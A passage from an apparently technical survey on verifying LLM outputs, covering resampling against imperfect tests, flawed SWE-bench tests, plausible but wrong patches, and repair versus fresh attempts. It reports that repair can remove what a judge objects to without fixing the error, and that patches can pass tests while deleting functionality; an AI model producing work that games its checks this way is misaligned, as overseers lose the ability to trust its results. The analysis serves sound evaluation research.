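| 20 | 99% | 71% | 29% | under 1% |

With 20 samples, the generator almost certainly writes a correct program, but the loop returns a wrong one 29% of the time. Drawing more samples makes the loop less likely to return nothing, but it still returns, on average, five correct programs for every two wrong ones.

If the tests accepted only 1% of wrong programs, the ceiling would rise to 96%. False rejections lower the ceiling only when the tests also accept some wrong programs. If the tests rejected half of all correct programs and still accepted 10% of wrong ones, the ceiling would fall to 56%. If they never accepted a wrong program, just as a sound plan validator never accepts a wrong plan, rejecting half of the correct programs would require more attempts but leave the ceiling at 100%.

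Once a program has passed, drawing more samples and choosing at random among the passing ones doesn't make the chosen program more likely to be correct. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks, stopping at the first pass achieved about the same success rate with 5–25% less computation. The formula assumes that samples for a given task are independent, which is false when a model keeps producing the same wrong program.

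### Why a late pass deserves less trust

In the example above, a pass on the twentieth attempt is as trustworthy as a pass on the first, because the generator's chance of success is the same for every task. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so how trustworthy a pass is depends on how many attempts it took.

Stroebl and colleagues model Llama 3.1 8B's performance on HumanEval by dividing the tasks into easy and hard. Llama solves the easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, 87% of the time, and the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones. With these values, the formula gives an accuracy ceiling of 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones, so unlimited resampling would raise overall accuracy from 56% to only 72%.

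A failed first attempt is also evidence that the task is hard. One rejection raises the probability of a hard task from 42% to 83%, and a second raises it to 97%. As a result, a program that passes is correct 84% of the time on the first attempt, 58% on the second and only 42% on the third, even though the test suite is the same. Readers can't see this difference if the loop reports only "all tests passed", and recording the number of attempts would take almost no extra work.

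If a wrong program does harm, the loop should stop early even when computing is free. In an experiment with four models on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and a wrong one as a loss of up to 8. With a loss of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. They calculated that at a loss of 10, almost every model in the study would do more harm than good from the first attempt. The net gain declined much more slowly for some models than others, and the researchers could not explain why.

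Weak tests are concentrated in certain tasks. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP exercises, more than 10% of the passing programs were wrong. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for CodeContests and found that on most tasks no wrong programs passed the public tests, while on a few tasks many did. The average false-acceptance rate is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on any particular task, and adding tests helps most where the existing ones are weakest.

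### Stronger generators and fixed tests

The false-acceptance rate also depends on which model wrote the program. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The models ranked in almost the same order by this rate as by accuracy.

Iyengar doesn't measure the cause for unit tests, but a likely one is that a weak model's wrong programs fail on almost any input, while a strong model's fail only on unusual inputs, which short test suites leave out. Some of GPT-4o's "wrong" programs may also be acceptable answers to an ambiguous exercise. Such disputed cases make up a larger share of a model's failures when it makes fewer real mistakes.

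Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives. This and Iyengar's finding can both be true, because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 85% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's rates for Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o, 88% of the weak model's passing programs would be correct, compared with 95% of the strong model's. The strong model's figure is higher because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though a larger share of them pass.

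That advantage disappears on hard tasks. If the strong model is right on only 10% of tasks, and the tests still accept 31% of its wrong programs, only 26% of its passing programs will be correct. A test suite that worked well with last year's model may need another check before it is used with a new model on harder tasks.

Verifiers that give scores, unlike pass/fail tests, have a passing score that can be adjusted for each generator. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models, which are models trained to score answers. With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 accepted the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. When Iyengar set the passing score separately for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the difference disappeared.

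### When there is only one attempt

False rejections can do more damage than false acceptances when the loop has few attempts. Iyengar shows this on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark with hidden tests that OpenAI audited. An agent writes a patch (a change to the project's code) for each of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. In this experiment, an LLM also estimated the probability that each patch was correct, without running it.

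With one patch per bug, the agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs. The rate fell to 25.1% when the loop withheld every patch that the LLM gave a probability below 50%. The LLM therefore rejected about 23% of the correct patches, and the loop had no other patches to try for those bugs.

With one sample, the formula gives a success rate of *tp*, which can't exceed *p*, because a filter can remove correct patches but never add any. This measure treats a wrong patch and no patch as equally bad, so a user who would much rather have no patch than a wrong one might still want the filter.

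Iyengar's planning method, which chooses settings from a small labelled trial, used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Submitting the patch with the highest score worked even better, beating the best of three fixed thresholds by 4.4 percentage points with 16 attempts. A weak verifier can be useful for ranking candidates even when it is too unreliable to reject them. A majority vote of several LLM judges can also help, but only if they make different mistakes.

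### Tests that reject correct patches

Some of the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified are also faulty. OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 35.5% of the problems had tests that were too narrow, requiring implementation details that a correct fix doesn't need. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, checking for things the problem description didn't mention.

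In one narrow case, the task was to make a Python diagram tool read type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the task description, so a working patch that uses any other name fails before any checks run. In one wide case, the original developers had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once. The task description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three.

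A developer wrote such tests to check one change, and they are reasonable for that purpose. They became a problem only when the benchmark used them to judge other solutions.

A resampling loop with a test like this can be worse than no loop. If the test rejects every correct program, *t* is 0 and so is the ceiling. The loop then discards every correct program it samples and continues until a wrong one passes or the budget runs out.

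Estimates of how common the problem is vary. The research group Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. OpenAI's figures imply that at least 82 of the 500 problems (16%) are flawed, even if every problem outside its audit is sound. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of three of the projects to review 31 patches that had failed the tests. The maintainers would have accepted a patch for only 1 of the 27 problems involved. These results are compatible, because many patches that fail a flawed test are also wrong for other reasons, and OpenAI chose to audit problems that models kept failing.

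*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) examined the effect of overly strict tests more directly, by loosening one suspect requirement in the tests and regrading patches that had failed. On problems flagged as too strict, 64–72% of the regraded patches passed, compared with 32% on problems without a flag. Loosening any test will let more patches through, some of them wrong, so the difference between the two groups is more informative than either figure alone.

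OpenAI at first recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew this advice after its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were also broken. Some tests were too strict and others too lax. Human reviewers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. By then, the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, more than the roughly 70% that the audit estimated were sound.

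### Plausible patches before LLMs

Researchers in automated program repair encountered false acceptances long before LLMs wrote patches. Earlier systems made many small changes to a faulty program and kept the first version that passed the tests. Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests, and "correct" only if it fixes the fault.

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, examined the possible patches for 69 real defects in eight large programs. Two systems, SPR and Prophet, could reach a correct patch for at most 24 of these defects, and usually only one correct patch per defect. Plausible but wrong patches were typically hundreds of times more common than correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times more common. GenProg, a well-known older system, produced a correct patch for only one of the defects. Most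 patches from GenProg and similar systems simply deleted functionality.

The exception was the programming language PHP, where plausible patches outnumbered correct ones by only tens to one. PHP's test suite had at least ten times as many tests as that of any other program in the study.

Widening the search gave the systems more correct patches to find, but they often found fewer. The larger search took longer and was more likely to find a plausible but wrong patch first. This is another form of the resampling ceiling, with a very small *p*.

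SPR and Prophet did better by using information besides the tests. SPR used hand-written rules to decide which patches to try first, and Prophet learned from patches that people had written. Their standard search included a correct patch for 19 defects. The first patch to pass the tests was correct for 11 of these with SPR and 15 with Prophet. LLMs have a similar advantage, since their edits are much more likely to be sensible than random ones.

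The program that runs the tests can also cause errors. Wu and colleagues recount that one early evaluation used the patched PHP interpreter to help judge that interpreter's own test results. Such errors still occur. On SWE-bench Verified, correcting the code that reads the test logs changed the recorded outcome of 79 patches, although the patches and tests stayed the same.

### How many accepted patches are wrong

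The number of false acceptances that researchers find on SWE-bench Verified depends heavily on their method. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents. They asked an LLM to write wrong patches that would pass the existing tests, then to write new tests that would catch them. They compared the results with those of UTBoost, an earlier tool for adding tests. Wu and colleagues report similar figures for PatchDiff, a study of 877 passing patches from three systems.

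| Further check on patches that had passed | Patches checked | Patches that failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests added by UTBoost | 11,041 | 105 (1%) |
| Tests added by SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 2,184 (20%) |
| All of the project's own tests | 877 | 68 (8%) |
| Same behaviour as the developers' fix on generated inputs | 877 | 260 (30%) |

With the SWE-ABS tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. Yu and colleagues describe all 2,184 rejected patches as incorrect, but this is too confident, because they found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 problems required particular features of the developers' own fix, and they had to correct those tests. Excluding those 53 problems, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches, or 15%.

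The leading example from Yu and colleagues shows how hard it is to decide whether a patch is wrong. The task was to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out this step and still passed the original tests, but they would crash if the password were a number. That is a real defect if Django allows numeric passwords, but Yu and colleagues don't mention such passwords in their summary of the issue.

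PatchDiff has the same difficulty. The study inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix. It judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. A difference in behaviour is a good reason to look more closely at a patch, but weak grounds for rejecting it. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches from an early GPT-4 agent, in which 12.75% were wrong but had passed. Together, these studies make it plausible that roughly 10–20% of passing patches are wrong, though their agents, patches and standards differ.

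Projects need more from a patch than correct behaviour. METR asked four maintainers to review 296 patches by AI agents and 47 by people, without telling them which were which. The maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for them accepting just 68% of the human patches that their projects had actually merged. Some of the rejected patches were wrong, but others only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. The agents also had no chance to respond to the reviews, which a human contributor would normally have.

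All of these patches passed tests that people had written. A coding agent fixing a new bug usually has no such tests and must write its own. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 bugs in which LLMs generated the tests. Among the patches that passed these tests, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's hidden tests. When Claude revised its patches using the generated tests, 22 more patches passed them, but only 8 more also passed the hidden tests.

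A generated test can reproduce a bug and still be bad at distinguishing correct patches from incorrect ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures this on 619 tasks, each with about 45 patches that had passed the official tests and 89 that had failed them. Wu and colleagues report that the best set-up wrote tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix for 59.29% of the tasks. Its tests did this and also matched the official result on every sampled patch for only 9.21%. This standard is strict because one mismatch among more than a hundred patches counts as failure, and the official results are themselves sometimes wrong.

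### Security patches

A false acceptance is especially dangerous in a security fix, because attackers look for inputs that the tests left out. An automated repair system usually replays the known attack against the patched program and then runs the project's tests. A patch can pass both checks without removing the vulnerability. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes patches that guard the crash site but leave the underlying fault open to attack by another route. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes a cruder patch that stops the attack by removing an important function.

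*CodeMechanic* (2026) reports a manual review of all 51 of its system's patches that had stopped the known attack. Seventeen broke something the program was supposed to do. Another 17 blocked the reported fault but didn't do everything the developers' repair did, and the remaining 17 were equivalent to that repair.

*P2Patch* (2026) tries to attack each accepted patch. In tests on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, its attacking component found a way around an accepted patch in 41% of runs. The system adds every successful attack to the checks and requests another patch, so the verifier becomes stricter as the loop runs. The loop raised one measure of protection against held-out attacks from 0.781 to 0.847 and another from 0.421 to 0.625, compared with a single repair from the same starting information.

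## Repairing one output repeatedly, compared with starting afresh

A resampling loop that wrongly rejects a correct program wastes an attempt but doesn't make the next sample worse. A repair loop that makes the same mistake returns the correct program to the generator with incorrect feedback, and the generator may then replace it with a broken version.

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop, deliberately set up to go wrong, that replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. A small model correctly answered $75 to a school-level word problem that involved counting 10-minute billing intervals. The same model then judged the answer eight times and accepted it only four times, so the loop sent it back for repair. The researchers had changed the interval to 17 minutes in the problem statement used for the repair, and the model revised its answer to $40.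 When it judged the new answer against the original problem, it accepted it in six of eight votes.

### How repair changes the share of correct outputs

Wu and colleagues describe repair with two probabilities. A repair fixes a wrong output with probability α and breaks a correct one with probability β. If a share *Q* of the outputs is correct and the generator repairs all of them, the new share is

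*Q*′ = *Q*(1 − β) + (1 − *Q*)α.

Suppose 70 of 100 outputs are correct, and each round of repair fixes a wrong output with probability α = 0.2 and breaks a correct one with probability β = 0.3. On average, the first round breaks 21 of the 70 correct outputs and fixes 6 of the 30 wrong ones, which leaves 55 correct. The second round lowers the share of correct outputs from 55% to 47.5%. Further rounds bring it closer to α/(α + β), which is 40% here. At that level, repair breaks as many outputs as it fixes. A weaker generator that started with 20% correct would climb towards the same 40%, so the same repair step can help one generator and harm another.

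These figures are for repairing every output. A working loop repairs only the outputs that the verifier rejects, which can reverse the result. For example, a judge that rejects 10% of correct outputs and accepts 20% of wrong ones sends back 7 of the 70 correct outputs, of which about 2 break, and 24 of the 30 wrong ones, of which about 5 get fixed. If α and β are the same for rejected outputs as for all outputs, the share of correct outputs rises to about 73% instead of falling to 55%.

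A repair can break a correct output only if the verifier has rejected that output. A verifier that never rejects correct outputs therefore prevents all such damage, however poor the repairs are, while one that rejects nearly every correct output prevents almost none.

### When another repair is worth trying

Wu and colleagues' stopping rule, VRR-Stop, estimates whether one more repair would do more good than harm. The loop first asks the judge about the same output several times. Let *b*₀ be the probability that the output is correct before any votes, *t* the chance that one vote accepts a correct output, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If *S* of *M* votes accept the output, Bayes' rule gives the updated probability

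*b* = *b*₀*t*^*S*(1 − *t*)^(*M*−*S*) / [*b*₀*t*^*S*(1 − *t*)^(*M*−*S*) + (1 − *b*₀)*f*^*S*(1 − *f*)^(*M*−*S*)].

One more repair then changes the chance of having a correct output by

(1 − *b*)α − *b*β.

The first term is the chance of fixing a wrong output, and the second is the chance of breaking a correct one. The loop repairs only if the result is positive, which happens when *b* is below α/(α + β). The table continues the example with α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, for a judge that accepts 80% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones in each vote.

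| Votes to accept, out of 8 | Probability that the output is correct | Expected change from one repair | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | +16 points | Repair |
| 4 | 32% | +4 points | Repair |
| 5 | 73% | −17 points | Stop |
| 6 | 94% | −27 points | Stop |

If four votes accepted the first version, the repaired version has a 36% chance of being correct before the judge looks at it, compared with 70% for a new output. Six votes to accept it would then raise this to 80%, compared with 94% for a new output.

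The loop stops when another repair is more likely to break the output than to fix it, even if the output is probably wrong. If repair breaks correct outputs much more often than it fixes wrong ones, the threshold may be 5%, and the loop will stop with an output that is 90% likely to be wrong. Such an output needs at least the label "tentative", and resampling or abstaining may be better than returning it.

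The method needs estimates of all four rates. Wu and colleagues estimate *t* and *f* without knowing which outputs are correct, by using repeated votes to look for two groups of outputs with different acceptance rates. They estimate α and β from up to 300 labelled pairs of outputs from before and after a repair. The update also assumes that the votes on an output are independent, which may not be true of repeated votes from one judge. Repeating a deterministic check adds no information because the verdict is always the same.

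### Keeping the earlier version

If the judge can barely tell correct outputs from wrong ones, the estimates become unreliable. Wu and colleagues propose a fallback for this case, VRR-Guard, which needs no estimates. It keeps the best version so far and replaces it only if a new version gets at least five more votes out of eight. In the billing example, the wrong answer had only two more votes than the correct one, so VRR-Guard would have returned the correct answer, $75.

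A margin of five is very cautious. An output with four votes can never be replaced, because another output would need nine. The fallback therefore stays close to doing no repair, which prevents harmful repairs but also misses improvements when repair would help.

### Can acceptance rise while quality falls?

People who run a repair loop usually know how many outputs the judge accepts, but not how many are correct. Wu and colleagues warn that acceptance can keep rising while quality falls. Their own formula for the acceptance rate shows that this requires more than a weak judge:

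acceptance rate = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*Q*.

The earlier judge accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. As the share of correct outputs falls from 70% to 55% and then to 47.5%, its acceptance rate falls from 69% to 58.5% and then to about 53%. If the acceptance rates for correct and wrong outputs, *t* and *f*, stay fixed and *t* is larger than *f*, acceptance and quality always move in the same direction. When the judge is only slightly better than chance, acceptance changes so little that random variation may hide the trend.

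The judge's acceptance rate and the share of correct outputs can diverge if the judge's error rates change or if repair favours outputs that fool the judge. Suppose the judge always accepts 90% of correct outputs, but the share of correct outputs falls from 70% to 55% while the judge's false-acceptance rate rises from 20% to 50%. The acceptance rate then rises from 69% to 72%. Repair alone could cause such a rise, because a revision may remove whatever the judge objected to without fixing the error.

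The experiment that included the billing problem offers weak evidence of this. The judge accepted a wrong answer in about 36% of single votes. If the votes were independent, a majority of eight would accept about 12% of wrong answers, but a majority accepted 24% of the answers that repair had broken. Either votes on the same answer tend to agree, or the broken answers were more convincing than other wrong ones, and these figures can't show which.

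### What happened when repair was harmful, and when it helped

The main experiment used 500 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. Five forced repairs reduced the share of correct answers from 70.0% to 11.6%, and the first repair alone reduced it to 24.6%. With VRR-Stop, the loop made an average of 0.72 repairs per problem and finished at 72.2%. This is only 2.2 percentage points better than no repair, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 4.8. The experiment therefore shows that VRR-Stop avoids the harm of forced repair, but not that it makes repair worthwhile.

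The harm was also largely an artifact of the experiment's design. As in the billing example, the generator received an altered problem for each repair, with a number or condition changed, while the judge and the grader kept the original. A repair that correctly solved the altered problem would often be wrong for the original. Wu and colleagues call this the stress setting. In their favourable setting, the generator received the original problem, and repair helped.

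| Model and problem used for repair | No repair | Five forced repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, altered | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, altered | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B, altered | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, altered | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

In the favourable setting, repair fixed 42% of wrong answers in the first round and broke only 2% of correct ones. Always repairing was the best policy, and both safeguards reduced the gain.

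VRR-Stop failed badly with Llama-3-8B. As a judge, this model rejected correct answers in 61% of votes, but VRR-Stop estimated the rate at 27% from 120 problems and at 8% from 300. With the 8% estimate, the loop treated ordinary rejections of correct answers as strong evidence of error and kept repairing those answers. The estimate got worse with more data because the judge accepted correct and wrong answers at almost the same rate, so the votes did not form two distinct groups for the method to find.

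The assumption of constant α and β also failed. Given the first-round rates, the formula predicts that Qwen2.5-3B would settle at about 29% correct in the stress setting, but it was at 12.2% after three repairs. In the favourable setting, the chance of fixing a wrong answer fell from 42% in the first round to 3% in the fifth, probably because the easy errors were fixed first. A rule that relies on first-round rates will tend to overestimate how much later repairs help.

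Wu and colleagues also report that a stronger verifier does not remove the risk. When the verifier was a model trained to score mathematical reasoning, five forced repairs still reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 72.7% to 9.7%. But forced repair ignores the verifier's verdict, so this result is only weak evidence of how well a strong verifier would protect correct answers in an ordinary loop. The stopping rule with the true error rates is a better test, and it finished at 66.3%, still below the 72.7% from leaving every answer alone.

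### Giving repair a placebo

When repair improves on a single attempt, part of the improvement comes from trying again, though researchers often credit all of it to repair. Two studies from 2026 separate the two effects in code generation by comparing repair with resampling and with a placebo, a message that resembles feedback but contains no information about the error.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 billion (1.5B), 3B and 7B parameters up to eight retries on each failed task from MBPP+, the extended set of short Python exercises. Every retry prompt contained the original task, and the table lists what else each one included.

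| Added to the retry prompt | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong (placebo) | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and real test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request to explain the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The first attempts solved 56.6%, 59.8% and 70.9% of the tasks. Giving the 1.5B model real test output appears to raise its success rate by 12.2 points over its first attempts, but the resulting rate is 6.1 points lower than with resampling. The four methods did not differ significantly at 7B, where asking for an explanation used 2.5 times as many output tokens as resampling.

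Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, the tendency of a model shown its failed program to make small edits to it instead of trying another approach. With the failed program in the prompt, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% under resampling. A longer prompt alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because adding solutions for two other tasks to the prompt had no measurable effect.

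7B parameters is not a sharp boundary. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, from another developer, had a solve rate 4.5 points lower with the placebo than with resampling, a significant loss. Across six model configurations, the loss was smaller when the model's first attempts were better. This fits the anchoring explanation, since a good model's failed program is more likely to be worth editing, but six configurations are too few to establish a general rule.

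### When counterexamples help

The second study, *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026), concentrates on 290 harder cases. Each case pairs a task with one of three small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) that had failed the task's visible tests in all eight earlier samples. Each method had four attempts per case, and a solution also had to pass tests that never appeared in any prompt.

| Retry prompt | Cases solved, out of 290 |
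|---|---|
| Task only (resampling) | 26 |
| Task, failed program and up to six counterexamples | 26 |
| Task and a notice of failure | 23 |
| Task and counterexamples, without the program | 15 |
| Task, failed program and generic advice (placebo) | 11 |
| Task and failed program | 8 |

Each counterexample was a failed test, giving an input and the result the program should have returned. Of the cases that only one of the two prompts solved, the prompt with counterexamples solved 22 and the placebo prompt solved 7. Both prompts had the same failed program, instructions and number of bullet points, so the difference probably comes from the content of the counterexamples, although the prompts also differed in length and wording.

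İşcan and Verma both found that showing a small model its own failed program, with no further information, is worse than asking again. Neither found a form of feedback that was significantly better than resampling. İşcan's sixth prompt, which included a notice of failure but not the program, solved almost as many cases as resampling. This suggests that the notice itself does little harm.

Verma and İşcan disagree about whether real test output is better than a placebo. Verma found no significant difference at any model size, while İşcan found a clear one. This conflict is probably smaller than it looks. In İşcan, counterexamples led to 15 more solved cases than the placebo did, or about 5% of 290. If real test output had the same effect on the 164 tasks that Verma's smallest model failed at first, about 8 more tasks would be solved and the overall solve rate would rise by 2 points. Verma's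 estimates of the difference were 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points, so the study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

The studies also differ in which program the model was shown for repair. Verma retried after any failed first attempt and always showed the model its latest program. İşcan showed it the program that had passed the most visible tests so far, which may be a better starting point for a repair. Resampling tied for first place in İşcan's study, even though it was at a disadvantage because ordinary sampling had already failed eight times on every case İşcan chose.

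Anchoring on a failed program can't explain all of İşcan's results. Prompting with counterexamples but no failed program to copy solved only 15 cases, while resampling solved 26. İşcan had not planned to test this difference, so it may be chance. Or a list of failed tests may draw a small model's attention to those inputs and away from the general task.

İşcan's positive result is also fragile. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the placebo did slightly better than the counterexamples, though only four cases separated them. İşcan then tried the combination of program and counterexamples on 69 cases where an earlier program had passed at least a third of the visible tests. The combination solved six more cases than resampling, which was not a significant difference, and only one more than the placebo.

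Both studies used small models on short exercises, but Li and Li found the same pattern with a 27-billion-parameter model and Lean proofs.

### Feedback without the failed attempt

A loop can prompt the model with information about a failure and leave out the failed output. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tests this with Qwen2.5-Coder models that write programs for robots. After each of 252 failures, the robot's surroundings were reset and the model wrote a new program from a prompt that described the failure but omitted the old code. This worked better than plain resampling.

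However, feedback from a different run worked about as well as a description of the actual failure, and so did a single fixed message for each task, so the description itself was not what helped. In a separate experiment, putting fixed guidance in the first prompt achieved a similar overall success rate with fewer tokens per solved task. The models apparently needed better instructions, which the first prompt could have included.

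In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (Li, Wu and Boulet, 2026), one fresh attempt also did better than repeated revision. With GPT-3.5 and a verifier that had access to the correct answers, a single regeneration averaged 76.9% on nine benchmarks, while three rounds of Reflexion, in which the model writes down what went wrong before trying again, averaged 70.7%. Regeneration had an advantage in this comparison because its prompts included lessons and worked corrections that a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, had prepared in advance.

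When an output consists of steps, a middle course is to keep the steps before the first error and sample the rest again. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) does this by asking the model to find its first wrong step. When a perfect verifier decided which answers needed correction, the method improved on ordinary step-by-step reasoning by 20–40%. It could not break correct answers in that setting, because a perfect verifier never sends them back. In the paper's tests without a perfect verifier, existing self-correction methods could break more answers than they fixed, while the new method still produced a small net gain.

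### Revision with perfect feedback

All these loops can fail because the feedback is poor or because the model makes poor use of it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, eliminated poor feedback as a cause. They gave 19 models writing tasks with requirements that a program can check completely, such as an exact number of words or a ban on certain words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, for example that the text was twelve words too long. The models could revise up to eight times, and the loop stopped at the first draft that met every requirement.

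Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Size predicted success poorly among the smaller models, since Llama 3.1 8B achieved 75.8% and Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. Better first drafts did not explain the differences. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts by Qwen3 14B to an exact length, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen3 14B 15.8%.

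Some models barely responded to the feedback. When Jiang and colleagues asked Qwen3 30B-A3B for revisions ranging from 10 words shorter to 20 words longer, its median change in length was zero. In 79–90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, the model returned at least one draft that was identical, character for character, to an earlier one.

Removing the earlier drafts and messages from the prompt helped models stop repeating themselves, but rarely led to success. On length tasks where the model had begun to repeat itself, this made the next draft more likely to be new, by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose only to 21.7% for Llama and 8.3% for GLM. On some other tasks, removing the history made repetition worse. The prompt still contained the latest draft, so the experiment does not show how well resampling from scratch would have done.

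### Larger and newer models

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) found that repair did at least as well as resampling for the three larger models. Each method had five attempts per HumanEval exercise, and the repair prompts contained the failed program and its error message.

| Model | Repair | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
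| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

The direction fits Verma's finding that failed attempts hinder better models less, but the evidence is weak. Arimbur generated repairs without randomness but resampled with a good deal of it, so the two methods differed in more than the feedback. The largest gap is six exercises out of 164. In another part of the study, Llama 3.3 70B's first-attempt success rate varied by three points between runs with the same prompt, more than repair's advantage for that model.

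The kind of error mattered too. Across Arimbur's seven models, repair eventually fixed about 77% of the HumanEval programs that failed because of an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong result. An undefined-name error almost identifies the fix, while a wrong result doesn't show where the fault is, so a fresh attempt has the most potential to help with wrong results.

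Evidence from frontier models is less direct. In an office-software exam reported in *Mind the Gap* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 68.8% as a coding agent, 32.6 points more than when it answered in a single turn. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 16.4 points from the same change. The agents could run their code and repair it, but they also had more tools and up to an hour per task, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from repair.

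*To Run or Not to Run* (2026) varies only whether a coding agent may execute code. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 64% of software problems with execution. Without it, the agent fixed 63% and used 56% fewer tokens. A capable model apparently gets many repairs right by reading the code. Tests are still needed to decide whether to accept the result.

How much a model gains from feedback also depends on who wrote the tests. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier work, concluded that self-correction works when reliable external feedback is available. It found no convincing success on general tasks with feedback from a prompted LLM. In *ExecCritic* (2026), models write tests for a software problem and use the results to repair their patches. GPT-5.6 improved with its own tests, and the gain was larger on SWE-bench Verified than on the harder SWE-Bench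 Pro.

Repair guided by its own tests lowered the smaller Qwen-3.5-35B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 61.2% to 57.3%. Repair guided by GPT-5.6's tests instead raised the score to 65.3%, and the benchmark's hidden tests raised it to 69.4%. The same model did the repairs each time. The score can fall only if repair breaks patches that were already correct, so Qwen's own tests must have rejected some working patches.

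## Pipelines that mix execution, rule and LLM checks

Many systems check the same output by running it, applying fixed rules and asking an LLM judge. For each check, the designer has to decide whether a fault blocks the output, sends it back for repair, or leaves a comment for someone to read later. This choice differs across three studies from 2026, which cover database queries, scientific programs and diagrams. All three also examined how often their weaker checks let errors through.

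### Questions about road crashes

In *From Questions to Queries to Insights*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe CrashDB-QA, their system for answering questions about 4.4 million road crashes in Wisconsin. An LLM turns each English question into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The system runs on the agency's own computers because crash records can be sensitive, so the study tested only small open models. The best of the nine, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, answered 242 of 300 test questions correctly without a judge.

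1. An LLM extracts what to measure, which crashes to include and how to group them. Ordinary code then finds the relevant columns in the agency's data dictionary.
2. The generator writes a query.
3. A validator rejects the query if it could change the data, uses a column that doesn't exist or isn't valid SQL.
4. The database runs the query, with limits on time and on the number of rows.
5. An LLM judge reads the question, the query and the first ten rows of the result, and passes or fails the answer.
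6. If the answer fails, ordinary code turns the judge's objections into a message and the generator tries again, for up to three rounds in total.
7. Another LLM call explains the result in a few sentences.

The validator and the database can block a query from producing a result, but the judge can only send a result back. If no attempt has passed after the last round, the system returns one of the failed attempts and records that it did not pass.

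Optional rules also check the shape of the result. They reject an empty table, a column of zeros, a single row when the question requires a breakdown, or more than four groups in a breakdown by season. When these rules are switched on, a result must pass the judge and every rule. The rules are deterministic, but most are weak verifiers because a correct result can fail them. For example, the correct number of crashes can be zero.

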